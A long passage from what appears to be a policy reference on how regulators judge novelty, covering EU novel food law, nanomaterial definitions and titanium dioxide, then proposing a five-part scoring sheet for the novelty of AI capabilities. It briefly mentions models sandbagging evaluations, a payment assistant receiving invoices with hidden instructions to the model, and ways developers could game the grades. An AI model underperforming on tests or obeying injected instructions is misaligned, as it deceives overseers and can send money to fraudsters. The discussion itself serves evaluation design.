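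*Do novel foods win or lose from the EU’s Biotech Act?* (FoodNavigator, 2025) reports that the proposal excludes novel foods from regulatory sandboxes because some raise "ethical or cultural concerns". Those concerns have little to do with safety, and the exclusion closes off one way of gathering evidence under supervision. Britain already has a sandbox for cultivated meat. It will also keep responsibility for assessing such products under an agreement with the EU, according to *EU-UK reset agreement grants exemption for cultivated meat and precision fermentation* (Astley, 2026), from an advocacy group for alternative proteins.

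A separate food safety package would settle when ingredients made with modified microbes fall outside GMO law. The member states agreed on their position in September 2026, but FoodNavigator's *Omnibus X* (2026) still calls slow novel food approvals the biggest barrier to innovation. EFSA received seven applications and published two opinions in the first quarter of 2026, according to CIRS's *EU Novel Food Application Updates in Q1 2026* (2026).

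None of these changes moves the 1997 date. Chia has been on sale in the EU for 17 years and is still legally a novel food, so a company that wants to use it in a way the list doesn't cover needs new permission. Changes to existing entries on the list made up 45 of the 117 approvals from 2018 to 2023 and took an average of 18.7 months. For two-thirds of them, EFSA did not need to write a new safety opinion.

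A fixed date does have the advantage of not rewarding illegal sales. If any food stopped being novel after 25 years on the European market, a company could gain by selling it illegally and hoping that nobody noticed. The law could avoid this by counting only years of authorised sale, and only if the company had monitored the food for the harms that worried EFSA. Under that rule, chia could leave the list in 2034.

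### When a material counts as nano

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is roughly 80,000 nanometres wide. Most definitions of nanomaterials use a range of 1 to 100 nanometres. Materials can behave differently at this scale, partly because more of the material is at the surface, where it can react with its surroundings. For a spherical particle of diameter d,

surface area ÷ volume = 6/d

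Halving the diameter of the particles therefore doubles the surface area of the same amount of material. The surface area grows smoothly as the particles shrink, with no jump at 100 nanometres. Going from 101 to 99 nanometres increases the surface area by only 2%.

Under the Commission's recommended definition, issued in 2011 and revised in 2022, a material is a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles measure 1 to 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. A powder with 51 particles 50 nanometres wide for every 49 that are 500 nanometres wide therefore qualifies, although the small particles make up only about 0.1% of its weight. A rule based on weight would have missed them, which is a good reason to count particles instead. But a powder with 49 small particles for every 51 large ones would fall outside the definition, even though people's exposure would be almost the same.

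The rule also measures the share of small particles rather than their amount. A worker who handles a lot of powder with 40% small particles may breathe in many more of them than one who handles a little powder with 60%.

EU novel food law has its own definition of a nanomaterial, with no 50% rule. It covers intentionally made materials with dimensions "of the order of 100 nm or less", and larger clumps that still behave like nanomaterials. A powder can therefore count as a nanomaterial under one EU definition but not the other. Only one of the 61 novel foods approved from 2018 to 2023 was an engineered nanomaterial, a form of iron.

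Any such range groups very different particles together. Gilligan pointed out in *Flexibility, Clarity, and Legitimacy* (2006) that particles of 10 nanometres can easily pass into cells or the bloodstream, while those of 100 nanometres generally can't. Gilligan also noted that diesel exhaust and the long-established carbon black industry, which makes a black pigment, were far larger sources of nanoscale material than nanotechnology companies.

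### Size or function?

Concern about engineered nanoparticles grew out of research on more familiar particles. According to *A short history of the toxicology of inhaled particles*, toxicologists already knew that a particle's surface area and reactivity affected how harmful it was, and they suspected that tiny particles from combustion caused much of the harm from air pollution.

In a 2004 report requested by the British government, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that regulators treat chemicals in nanoparticle form as new substances, even if the same chemical was already in use as a coarser powder. The rules at the time let a company switch from one form to the other without new safety tests, because the chemical was the same.

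In 2008, the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, another British advisory body, concluded that regulators should focus on what a material does rather than how small it is. Nanoscale silver, for example, releases ions that kill bacteria, so it could harm useful microbes in a sewage works, while gold particles of the same size would not raise that concern.

The Royal Commission's focus on function explains the danger better than size does, but it is harder to apply at the start. A company can measure the size of its particles before anyone has tested what they do. Regulators can therefore use size to decide which materials to examine, then use function to decide what to test. The EU's chemicals law now works partly this way. Since 2020, companies have had to supply separate safety information on the nanoscale forms of a chemical, a requirement that triggers scrutiny rather than a higher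 risk tier.

### Maynard's three questions

Andrew Maynard, a specialist in the risks of new materials, once strongly supported a regulatory definition of nanomaterials but later changed his mind. In Nanowerk's *Why we don't need a regulatory definition for nanomaterials* (2011), he argues that size affects risk from tens of micrometres, where particles become small enough to enter the body, down to a few nanometres. Different kinds of harm appear at different sizes, and no general rule applies only below 100 nanometres. He worried that people would mistake a politically chosen boundary for a scientific one.

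The slides *Nanomaterials and beyond* (Maynard, 2011) include the example of a plant-based product for cleaning up oil spills. It formed clusters of molecules 1 to 4 nanometres wide, similar to those ordinary soap forms in water. Campaigners urged the US Environmental Protection Agency to refuse the product as a release of nanoscale chemicals.

With the toxicologists Martin Philbert and David Warheit, Maynard proposed three criteria for deciding which new materials need more research:

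- **Emergent risk:** Could the material cause harm in a way that existing methods would not reveal or control?
- **Plausibility:** Is there a scientific reason to think this could really happen?
- **Impact:** How much harm could result if nobody dealt with it?

Carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, are an example. Tests on graphite, another form of carbon, would not reveal the dangers of a long, stiff fibre. Harm is plausible because asbestos fibres have a similar shape, and in a 2008 experiment long nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation in mice. The impact could be serious for workers who breathe them in. The oil-spill cleaner would probably fail the first question, despite its smaller size.

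Maynard also suggested giving regulators a list of nine or ten attributes, each with a value that would trigger action. NANOTEC's *Don't Define Nanomaterials* explains that regulators would adjust these values as evidence grew. The list would be more predictable than the three criteria, which leave a lot to judgment.

The Commission's research centre defended the need for a definition in a letter to *Nature*. That was reasonable, because a company has to know whether a labelling or reporting duty applies to its product. A regulator could use a size range to decide who must report, and Maynard's questions to decide which materials to investigate. AI regulators could likewise use a compute threshold to decide who must report.

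### Titanium dioxide

Manufacturers have used titanium dioxide, a white pigment, for about a century in paint, medicines, toys and food. It has been the subject of two disputes in the EU, one about inhaling it and the other about eating it.

The inhalation dispute began in 2016, when a French agency proposed classifying titanium dioxide as a carcinogen when inhaled. An EU scientific committee agreed that it was a suspected carcinogen, and in 2019 the Commission adopted that classification for certain powders. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025) gives the threshold as at least 1% of particles with a diameter of 10 micrometres or less. That diameter is 100 times the upper limit for nanomaterials, because the concern was about dust in the lungs and most of that dust is larger than nanoscale.

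Manufacturers sued, and in 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the classification. The case depended on a rat study published in 1995. Titanium dioxide particles clump together with gaps between them, so the dust fills more of the lung than the same weight of solid material would. If the committee assumed too high a density, it may have underestimated how badly the dust had overloaded the rats' lungs. Tumours in overloaded lungs would be weaker evidence that the substance itself causes cancer.

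In February 2025, an adviser to the Court of Justice recommended overturning the annulment, but the Court upheld it on 1 August. It found that the General Court had overstepped by deciding for itself which density was right, but that the committee had still failed to consider all the relevant factors. The Court did not find titanium dioxide dust safe, but the classification is now void, and eco-INSTITUT (2025) notes that the labelling duties have ended with it.

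The dispute about eating titanium dioxide ended differently. EFSA reviewed it as a food additive in 2016 and found no cause for concern but asked for more studies. In 2021, after considering thousands of newer publications and applying new guidance on very small particles, EFSA could no longer rule out that the additive damaged DNA. The EU banned it from food in 2022. Health Canada in 2022 and a UN expert committee in 2023 examined much of the same evidence and did not find it strong enough to justify a ban.

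| Step | What drove it |
|---|---|
| Proposal of 2016 and classification of 2019 | A new assessment of mostly old animal studies |
| EFSA's 2021 opinion and the food ban of 2022 | New studies, new guidance and remaining uncertainty |
| Court rulings of 2022 and 2025 | A flaw in the assessment of one study |

None of these steps was taken because the additive was new. Interest in nanomaterials contributed indirectly by leading to better methods for testing an old product. The particle-count rule would have been a poor guide, since EFSA put the share of nanoscale particles in the additive at no more than 50%, right at the rule's boundary.

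### Reviewing old products on a schedule

EFSA reviewed titanium dioxide in 2016 as part of an EU-mandated programme to reassess every food additive permitted before 20 January 2009. The EU has no such programme for ordinary foods that were on sale before May 1997. A government can restrict one of these foods if it learns of a danger, but nobody is required to look for dangers.

A review based on novelty would never have covered grapefruit, which people had been eating for well over a century when its interaction with medicines was discovered. Around 1989, Canadian researchers studying how alcohol affected a blood-pressure drug used grapefruit juice to hide the taste of the alcohol, and found by accident that the juice greatly increased the amount of the drug in people's blood. Doctors now warn patients not to combine grapefruit with many common medicines.

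Reassessing every old food would be expensive and would mostly confirm that foods such as bread and apples are safe. The additive programme was more manageable because it covered a limited list, and EFSA could start with the additives that raised the most concern. An AI regulator could do the same for old systems that make important decisions, and set a deadline for the bank to check its fifteen-year-old formula for wrongful refusals.

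## How evaluators could measure the novelty of an AI capability

Existing legal tests would measure the novelty of an AI capability poorly. A fixed cutoff date would soon classify almost every AI system as new, as has happened with novel foods, and a compute threshold can miss a small model with an unfamiliar skill.

The procedure in this section is this reference's own proposal. It combines measures that researchers and regulators have already published, but nobody has tested the combination, and its cutoffs are only starting points. Evaluators would describe the capability, choose what to compare it with, and then grade five things from 0 to 3:

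- how far the model's abilities are from those of a reference model
- how much its results surprised forecasters
- whether it has new tools, permissions or uses
- how much relevant track record it has
- how much of the capability validated tests cover

They would assess hazard separately, so that a system doesn't look dangerous just because it is new.

### Defining the capability and the comparison set

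The description of a capability should cover the task, the tools, the conditions and the standard of performance. "Good at finance" is too vague to grade, but "reads twelve months of bank statements and estimates whether the applicant will repay, using no other data" is specific enough for two evaluators to look for the same evidence.

The comparison set lists the models, uses and records that count as prior experience on a given date. Nothing will look new if the set is "software that processes text", and almost everything will if it is "scorers that this bank has already used". For the bank's language-model scorer, a sensible set would be all credit scorers whose error records the regulator can inspect. This would include a scorer in another country if its records are available, but not a rival's secret scorer, because the regulator can't learn from it.

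Evaluators should settle the description of the capability and the comparison set before they see any test results. Otherwise, a developer could argue for whichever comparison makes its system look most familiar.

### Distance from a reference model

A comparison of average test scores depends heavily on which questions the tests contain. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) address this by first rating each question on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and understanding other people's minds. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a written description and three examples for each level. For example, a puzzle might ask where Sally will look for her marble after Anne moves it while Sally is away. That puzzle might be level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative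 reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. They call the result ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, provided that the question's levels on the other scales are no higher. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural sciences. Its average accuracy on the questions used to calculate that figure was 62%. Adding many more level-5 questions would push the average below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3. The ability also wouldn't change if somebody released a better model, because the calculation uses only Llama's own results.

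Evaluators could compare a new model's abilities with those of a reference model, scale by scale. In this invented example, the two models are equal on the other 14 scales:

| Scale | Reference model | New model | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logical reasoning | 3.8 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 3.9 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Knowledge of applied sciences | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Understanding other minds | 2.6 | 4.1 | 1.5 |

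The 1.5-level gap in understanding other minds could matter a great deal if the new model negotiates with people or tries to persuade them. The average gap across all 18 scales hides this, because it is about 0.12 levels and makes the model look like a minor update. Evaluators should therefore grade the largest gap on any scale relevant to the capability.

ADeLe's first version covers only text, and few of its questions require much social or spatial reasoning, so it could miss the gap shown in the table. Measuring abilities also doesn't capture tendencies. A new model may be no better than the old one at logging in to somebody else's account but much more inclined to do it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes ways to measure such tendencies and uses ADeLe's scales to describe the prompts. Evaluators could add a tendency to the comparison whenever it is relevant to the capability.

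A simpler method can help evaluators choose the reference model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, where GPT-4 from March 2023 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Evaluators can use this scale to compare models that never took the same test. But two models with the same overall score can differ widely on the ability being evaluated, because models specialise. Several of Anthropic's models did better than their overall scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's tended to do the reverse.

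### Surprise

If experts expected a result, they have probably had a chance to prepare for it. Evaluators can measure surprise by comparing the result with a forecast made beforehand:

z = (observed score − forecast score) ÷ forecast error

The forecast error is the typical size of the forecaster's past mistakes, measured as a standard deviation. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a model will complete 40% of a set of tasks, with an error of 5 percentage points, and the model completes 55%. Then

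z = (55 − 40) ÷ 5 = 3

If forecast errors followed a normal distribution, a z of 3 or more would occur about once in 740 forecasts. Large misses are more common than that in real forecasts, so a z of 3 is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove a breakthrough.

The z value depends heavily on the forecast error. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested whether AI models could predict benchmark scores from written descriptions of the tests. The best forecaster, GPT-5, was wrong by 14.7 points on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 18 if the errors follow a bell curve. With that error, the same result of 55% gives a z of only 0.8. Evaluators should therefore calculate the error from the forecaster's record on similar tasks and never rely on the forecaster's own estimate of it.

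The forecast also has to specify how testers will run the model. In early 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted early 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The forecast was 55% if developers put little effort into getting the best out of their models and 85% if they put in a lot. With an error of 5 percentage points, a score of 80% would give a z of 5 against the lower forecast and −1 against the higher one.

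A score far below the forecast deserves attention too. The testers may have used the model badly, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Some of the forecasts evaluators need may already exist. The EU's Code of Practice, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have already reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Caputo and colleagues propose that developers check their forecasts during training and consider extra precautions if a model's capabilities exceed those forecasts.

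### Sudden jumps and smooth trends

Forecasting assumes that capabilities are at least partly predictable, which was in dispute a few years ago. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google called an ability "emergent" if larger models had it but smaller ones didn't.

Strict scoring can create such a jump, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued. If a model has an independent probability p of getting each digit of a ten-digit answer right, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. Raising p from 80% to 95% raises the share of fully correct answers from 11% to 60%.

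Whole benchmarks can behave in the same way. Ho and colleagues model a score as an S-shaped function of the difference between a model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The slope α determines how quickly scores rise. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. On a benchmark with a slope of 5, that rate would take the top score from 6% to 50% in one year and to 94% in the next. Extending a straight line through earlier percentages would badly underestimate the jump to 50%, which a forecaster could anticipate by forecasting C and converting it to a score.

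The pace of AI progress does sometimes change. Ho and colleagues found that a trend fitted to data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because developers had begun to train models to reason at length before answering. They also built a detector for such accelerations, which raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average in simulated data with no acceleration. If it caught 90% of real accelerations and one period in ten contained one, only about one alarm in five would be genuine. That is enough to justify a closer look, but a law that moved models into a higher tier after every alarm would usually do so when no acceleration had occurred.

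Evaluators can use z without settling the dispute about emergence. If forecasters predicted a jump, the surprise grade is low, even if the ability appeared abruptly. The distance grade still records that the model can do something its predecessor couldn't.

### What happened on ARC-AGI-3

A jump in benchmark scores can easily mislead, as a benchmark launched in March 2026 shows. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a set of small puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. At launch, people could solve all the games, while the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, the first model to do so, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

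Those two figures suggest that AI acquired a new ability in eight months. But they come from different test setups. The foundation behind the benchmark has a standard setup, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. For OpenAI's models, it also uses one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The results for three successive OpenAI models are:

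| Model | Standard setup | Setup with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | No official score |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The first figure is from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and those for GPT-6 Astra are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes the foundation's standard score for GPT-6.2 Astra in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". Faisal (2026) also notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model's 100% depended on the special setup.

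The standard column shows the effect of a better model, since the setup stays the same, while the GPT-6 Astra row shows the effect of a changed test on a single model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the gap in that row to the software around the model. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% mixes the two effects. If an evaluator forecast GPT-6 Astra's standard score perfectly but compared the forecast with the 99.9%, an assumed error of 5 points would give a false z of 7.4.

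OpenAI and ARC Prize, which makes the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, disagree about which test setup is fairer. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol improved once it could keep its reasoning, which the official setup had discarded after every move. OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with the software around it. ARC Prize replied that only a standard setup without company-specific settings allows a fair comparison between companies.

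The standard setup is better for deciding which model is more capable, but a regulator who wants to know what customers can do with a model should test it with the features those customers will have. The Code of Practice takes this second approach by requiring tests to match the model's expected use, including its tools.

GPT-6 Astra's skill at these games seems to be mostly a much better version of an ability that earlier models had in part. With its memory features on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. GPT-6 Astra went much further, using fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. It also wrote itself unusually compact notes about each game's rules. ARC Prize had seen similar but less precise notes from other models. All the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so the score is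 weak evidence about less structured work.

Evaluators could avoid the confusion by running each model, old and new, in both the old and new setups. They should also record the reasoning effort setting, because GPT-6 Astra's standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on it alone.

### Tools, permissions and uses

A model can gain a new capability when someone connects it to a tool, even if the model itself is unchanged. ARC Prize saw this when it let GPT-6 Astra run code. In one maze game, the model wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting guards' movements.

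The Code of Practice calls such features "affordances". Its list includes access to tools, computing power and physical systems, as well as the level of human oversight. The evaluator should ask what the system can now do without a person's approval, rather than count the changes, because gaining access to a bank account matters more than gaining ten new fonts. This measure also covers moving an old model to a new group of users or a new kind of decision.

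### Relevant track record

The evaluator should count only uses with similar tasks, tools and users, in which somebody would have noticed any harm. A system's total number of uses is usually the wrong figure. For example, an assistant may have answered two million emails without serious trouble, but that record doesn't show how it handles payments.

How much use is enough depends on the harm rate at which the stricter tier begins. In the earlier example, the strict tier for loan scorers begins at 2 wrongful refusals per 10,000 decisions. By the rule of three, a record of about 15,000 decisions with no wrongful refusals would be long enough. A tier that began at 2 harms per million decisions would require a record a hundred times as long.

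### Coverage by validated tests

The last measure is the share of expected use covered by a validated test, meaning one whose results have predicted performance on separate, realistic cases. A benchmark's name isn't enough to show that it measures an ability well, since Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks either lacked questions across the intended range of difficulty or also tested unrelated abilities.

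Suppose 60% of the bank's applicants have a regular salary, 25% are self-employed, 10% live on benefits or irregular income, and 5% try to influence the scorer through their payment descriptions. If the bank has validated tests for the first two groups, coverage is 85%. The evaluator should also name the worst harm that could occur in the untested 15%, because most of the danger may lie there.

An old system can score high on this measure if nobody has properly tested it, which fits the definition of novelty as a lack of relevant experience.

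### The scoring sheet

The "critical rate" in the table is the rate of harm that would move the system to another risk tier.

| Measure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (largest relevant gap) | Under 0.25 levels | 0.25 to under 0.5 | 0.5 to under 1 | 1 or more |
| Surprise (z, ignoring its sign) | Under 1 | 1 to under 2 | 2 to under 3 | 3 or more |
| Tools, permissions and uses | No change | Small extension of a familiar tool or use | New tool or use, with a person approving each important action | New power to take important actions without approval |
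| Track record | Excludes the critical rate in the same conditions | Excludes it in similar conditions | Some relevant use, but too little to exclude it | Almost no relevant monitored use |
| Tests | Cover at least 90% of expected use | 70% to under 90% | 40% to under 70% | Under 40% |

If the evidence for a grade is missing, the evaluator should write "unknown" and treat the grade as a 3 until someone supplies the evidence. Otherwise, a developer could get a low surprise grade by never making a forecast.

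The evaluator should keep the five grades separate. Adding them would hide the difference between a system with one large unknown (3, 0, 0, 0, 0) and one with three small unknowns (1, 1, 1, 0, 0). It would also count some changes several times, since a new tool usually makes the existing track record and tests less relevant. The offshore industry's grids merge their ratings into one category, which is convenient for deciding how much work to do but less useful for deciding what to test.

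### A new model and an old one

In the first invented case, the bank has used its language-model scorer for two years and now wants to upgrade it to the latest model. The inputs, decisions and staff checks stay the same. In the second, a company has used an AI assistant for two years to sort invoices and draft emails, and now wants to let it pay suppliers without human approval.

| Measure | New model in the loan scorer | Old assistant making payments |
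|---|---|---|
| Distance | **2:** gap of 0.7 in logical reasoning | **0:** same model |
| Surprise | **0:** forecast 90%, error 2, result 91% | **0:** forecast 95%, error 2, result 94% |
| Tools, permissions and uses | **0:** no change | **3:** can move money without approval |
| Track record | **2:** 10,000 trial decisions, one wrongful refusal | **3:** no payments |
| Tests | **0:** cover 92% of expected use | **2:** cover ordinary invoices, about 50% of the task |

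Under a rule based on the model's release date, regulators would examine the loan scorer and ignore the assistant. Based on the profiles, the assistant seems to be the higher priority, because it has never handled an invoice in which a fraudster has changed the account number or hidden an instruction to the model in the text.

None of these grades depends on how much money is at stake. If the company limited each payment to €50, the assistant would be less dangerous but just as new, so the limit belongs in the hazard assessment.

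### How the three positions would use the profiles

Raising the tier for novelty would require a rule that turns the five grades into one decision. If any grade of 3 raised the tier, the assistant would move up but the loan scorer would not. If grades of 2 also counted, the bank would face stricter duties every time it installed a noticeably better model. If the higher tier were provisional, the assistant would move back down once its grades had fallen.

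Those who consider novelty a bias would ignore the profiles and estimate the harm. Suppose the assistant makes 10,000 payments a month, sends one in 2,000 to the wrong account, and loses €3,000 each time. The expected loss is €15,000 a month, so they would put the assistant in the same tier as an old payment program that lost as much. But the error rate is hard to estimate, because the assistant has never made a payment and its tests cover only half of the task. The profile shows how little evidence there is for the estimate.

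If novelty should only trigger testing, each grade of 2 or 3 would lead to a particular test, and the results would determine the tier. The bank could run the old and new models on the same 50,000 past applications. If they agreed on 98%, staff would examine only the 1,000 on which they differed, plus a small sample of the rest in case both models made the same mistakes. The company could send its assistant fake invoices, then let it make payments of up to €100 while an employee checked every one.

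The scoring sheet suits this last approach best because it shows which evidence is missing, while a tier rule has to ignore most of that detail.

### Do evaluators agree?

A grade is of little use if it depends on who assigns it. Five people independently rated sample questions for Zhou and colleagues, and an index of their agreement ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the 18 scales. Researchers usually consider 0.7 good. GPT-4o's ratings correlated well with the consensus the five reached after discussion (0.86 on average). These results are encouraging, but rating a question's difficulty is probably easier than judging whether two uses of a model are similar.

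Simple percentages can exaggerate agreement when most systems get the same grade. Suppose two evaluators each give 80 of 100 systems a low grade and 20 a high one, and agree on 84. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

(0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

Evaluators' agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect. Two evaluators should therefore grade each system separately before they discuss it, and the regulator should keep their original grades. If the evaluators often differ on the same measure, its written descriptions need revision.

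### Expiry and appeals

Grades should fall as people gain experience. If the critical rate for the payment assistant is one wrong payment in 10,000, about 30,000 monitored payments without an error would lower its track-record grade to 0. That grade would apply only to similar payments. If the company then raised the limit from €100 to €100,000, fraudsters would have more reason to attack the system, and the evaluator would have to grade it again.

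Evaluators shouldn't treat an ability as familiar merely because several companies have it. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition in December 2026 with a score of 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline, so skill at such games is no longer confined to a few large companies. But releasing the code doesn't add to the track record until somebody uses the system and observes the results.

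A developer should be able to appeal a single grade by supplying the missing evidence, and different evaluators should decide the appeal. Outside researchers should also be able to argue that a grade is too low. Under the Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, so an appeal that needs new tests could reasonably take about six weeks.

### How developers could game the grades

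A developer could most easily lower its distance grade by choosing a reference model that makes its new model look less novel. It could also split a big change into small releases. If a model gains 1.2 levels of ability in six steps of 0.2, each step gets a grade of 0 when compared with the previous one. Chains of predicate devices allow the same drift. Comparing every release with the last model that had a full assessment would give a grade of 1 by the second step and 3 by the fifth.

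Forecasts are also easy to manipulate. A developer could secretly test the model, see a score of 55%, and then publicly forecast 55%. Or it could claim a margin of error of 20 points, so that almost no result counts as a surprise. Independent forecasters with published records would make both tricks harder, but they would need to make their forecasts before anyone, including the developer, had run the test.

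A developer could also make a model look weak by testing it in a poor setup, which in GPT-6 Astra's case would have hidden more than a third of its score. Or the developer could shift an overall capability index by splitting one benchmark in two, because Ho and colleagues' method would then give the same questions twice the weight. The regulator should therefore choose the benchmarks and have outside testers repeat some of the tests.

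### Testing the procedure on past releases

These grades are worth using only if they predict harm. Researchers could test this by grading a few hundred past releases, including old models that received new tools, and then checking which ones caused harm.

The graders would see only documents from before each release, with names removed where possible. They would still recognise some famous models and remember what went wrong. The researchers could ask them which systems they recognised and repeat the analysis without those systems. They could also use an AI grader whose training data ended before the release.

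A second group would rate each system's hazards and safeguards without seeing the novelty grades. The researchers would then count serious incidents during the first year and fit a model such as

ln(expected incidents) = ln(uses) + a + b × hazard + c × novelty grade

The uses term accounts for exposure, because a system used twice as often should have about twice as many incidents. Each of the five measures would need its own c. If c were 0.18 for track record, each additional grade would be associated with about 20% more incidents per use among systems with equal hazard ratings. If c were close to 0 with a narrow margin of error, that measure would add nothing to an ordinary risk assessment.

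Public incident databases lack the usage figures this study needs, so developers would have to supply them in confidence. Investigators would also have to look equally hard for incidents in old and new systems.

The study would also need about 200 incidents in total, even if every incident were independent, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rate 50% higher among very novel systems than among familiar ones with the same amount of use. There are unlikely to be that many severe incidents, so researchers would have to include near misses. They could not learn much from such a study about catastrophes that have never happened.

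The researchers should examine the spread of the results as well as the average. Suppose very novel systems cause no more incidents on average than their hazard ratings predict, but individual systems cause far more or far fewer. A higher tier for all of them would then burden many safe systems, even though tests could identify the dangerous ones. If nearly all novel systems caused more harm than predicted, evaluators should raise their hazard ratings.
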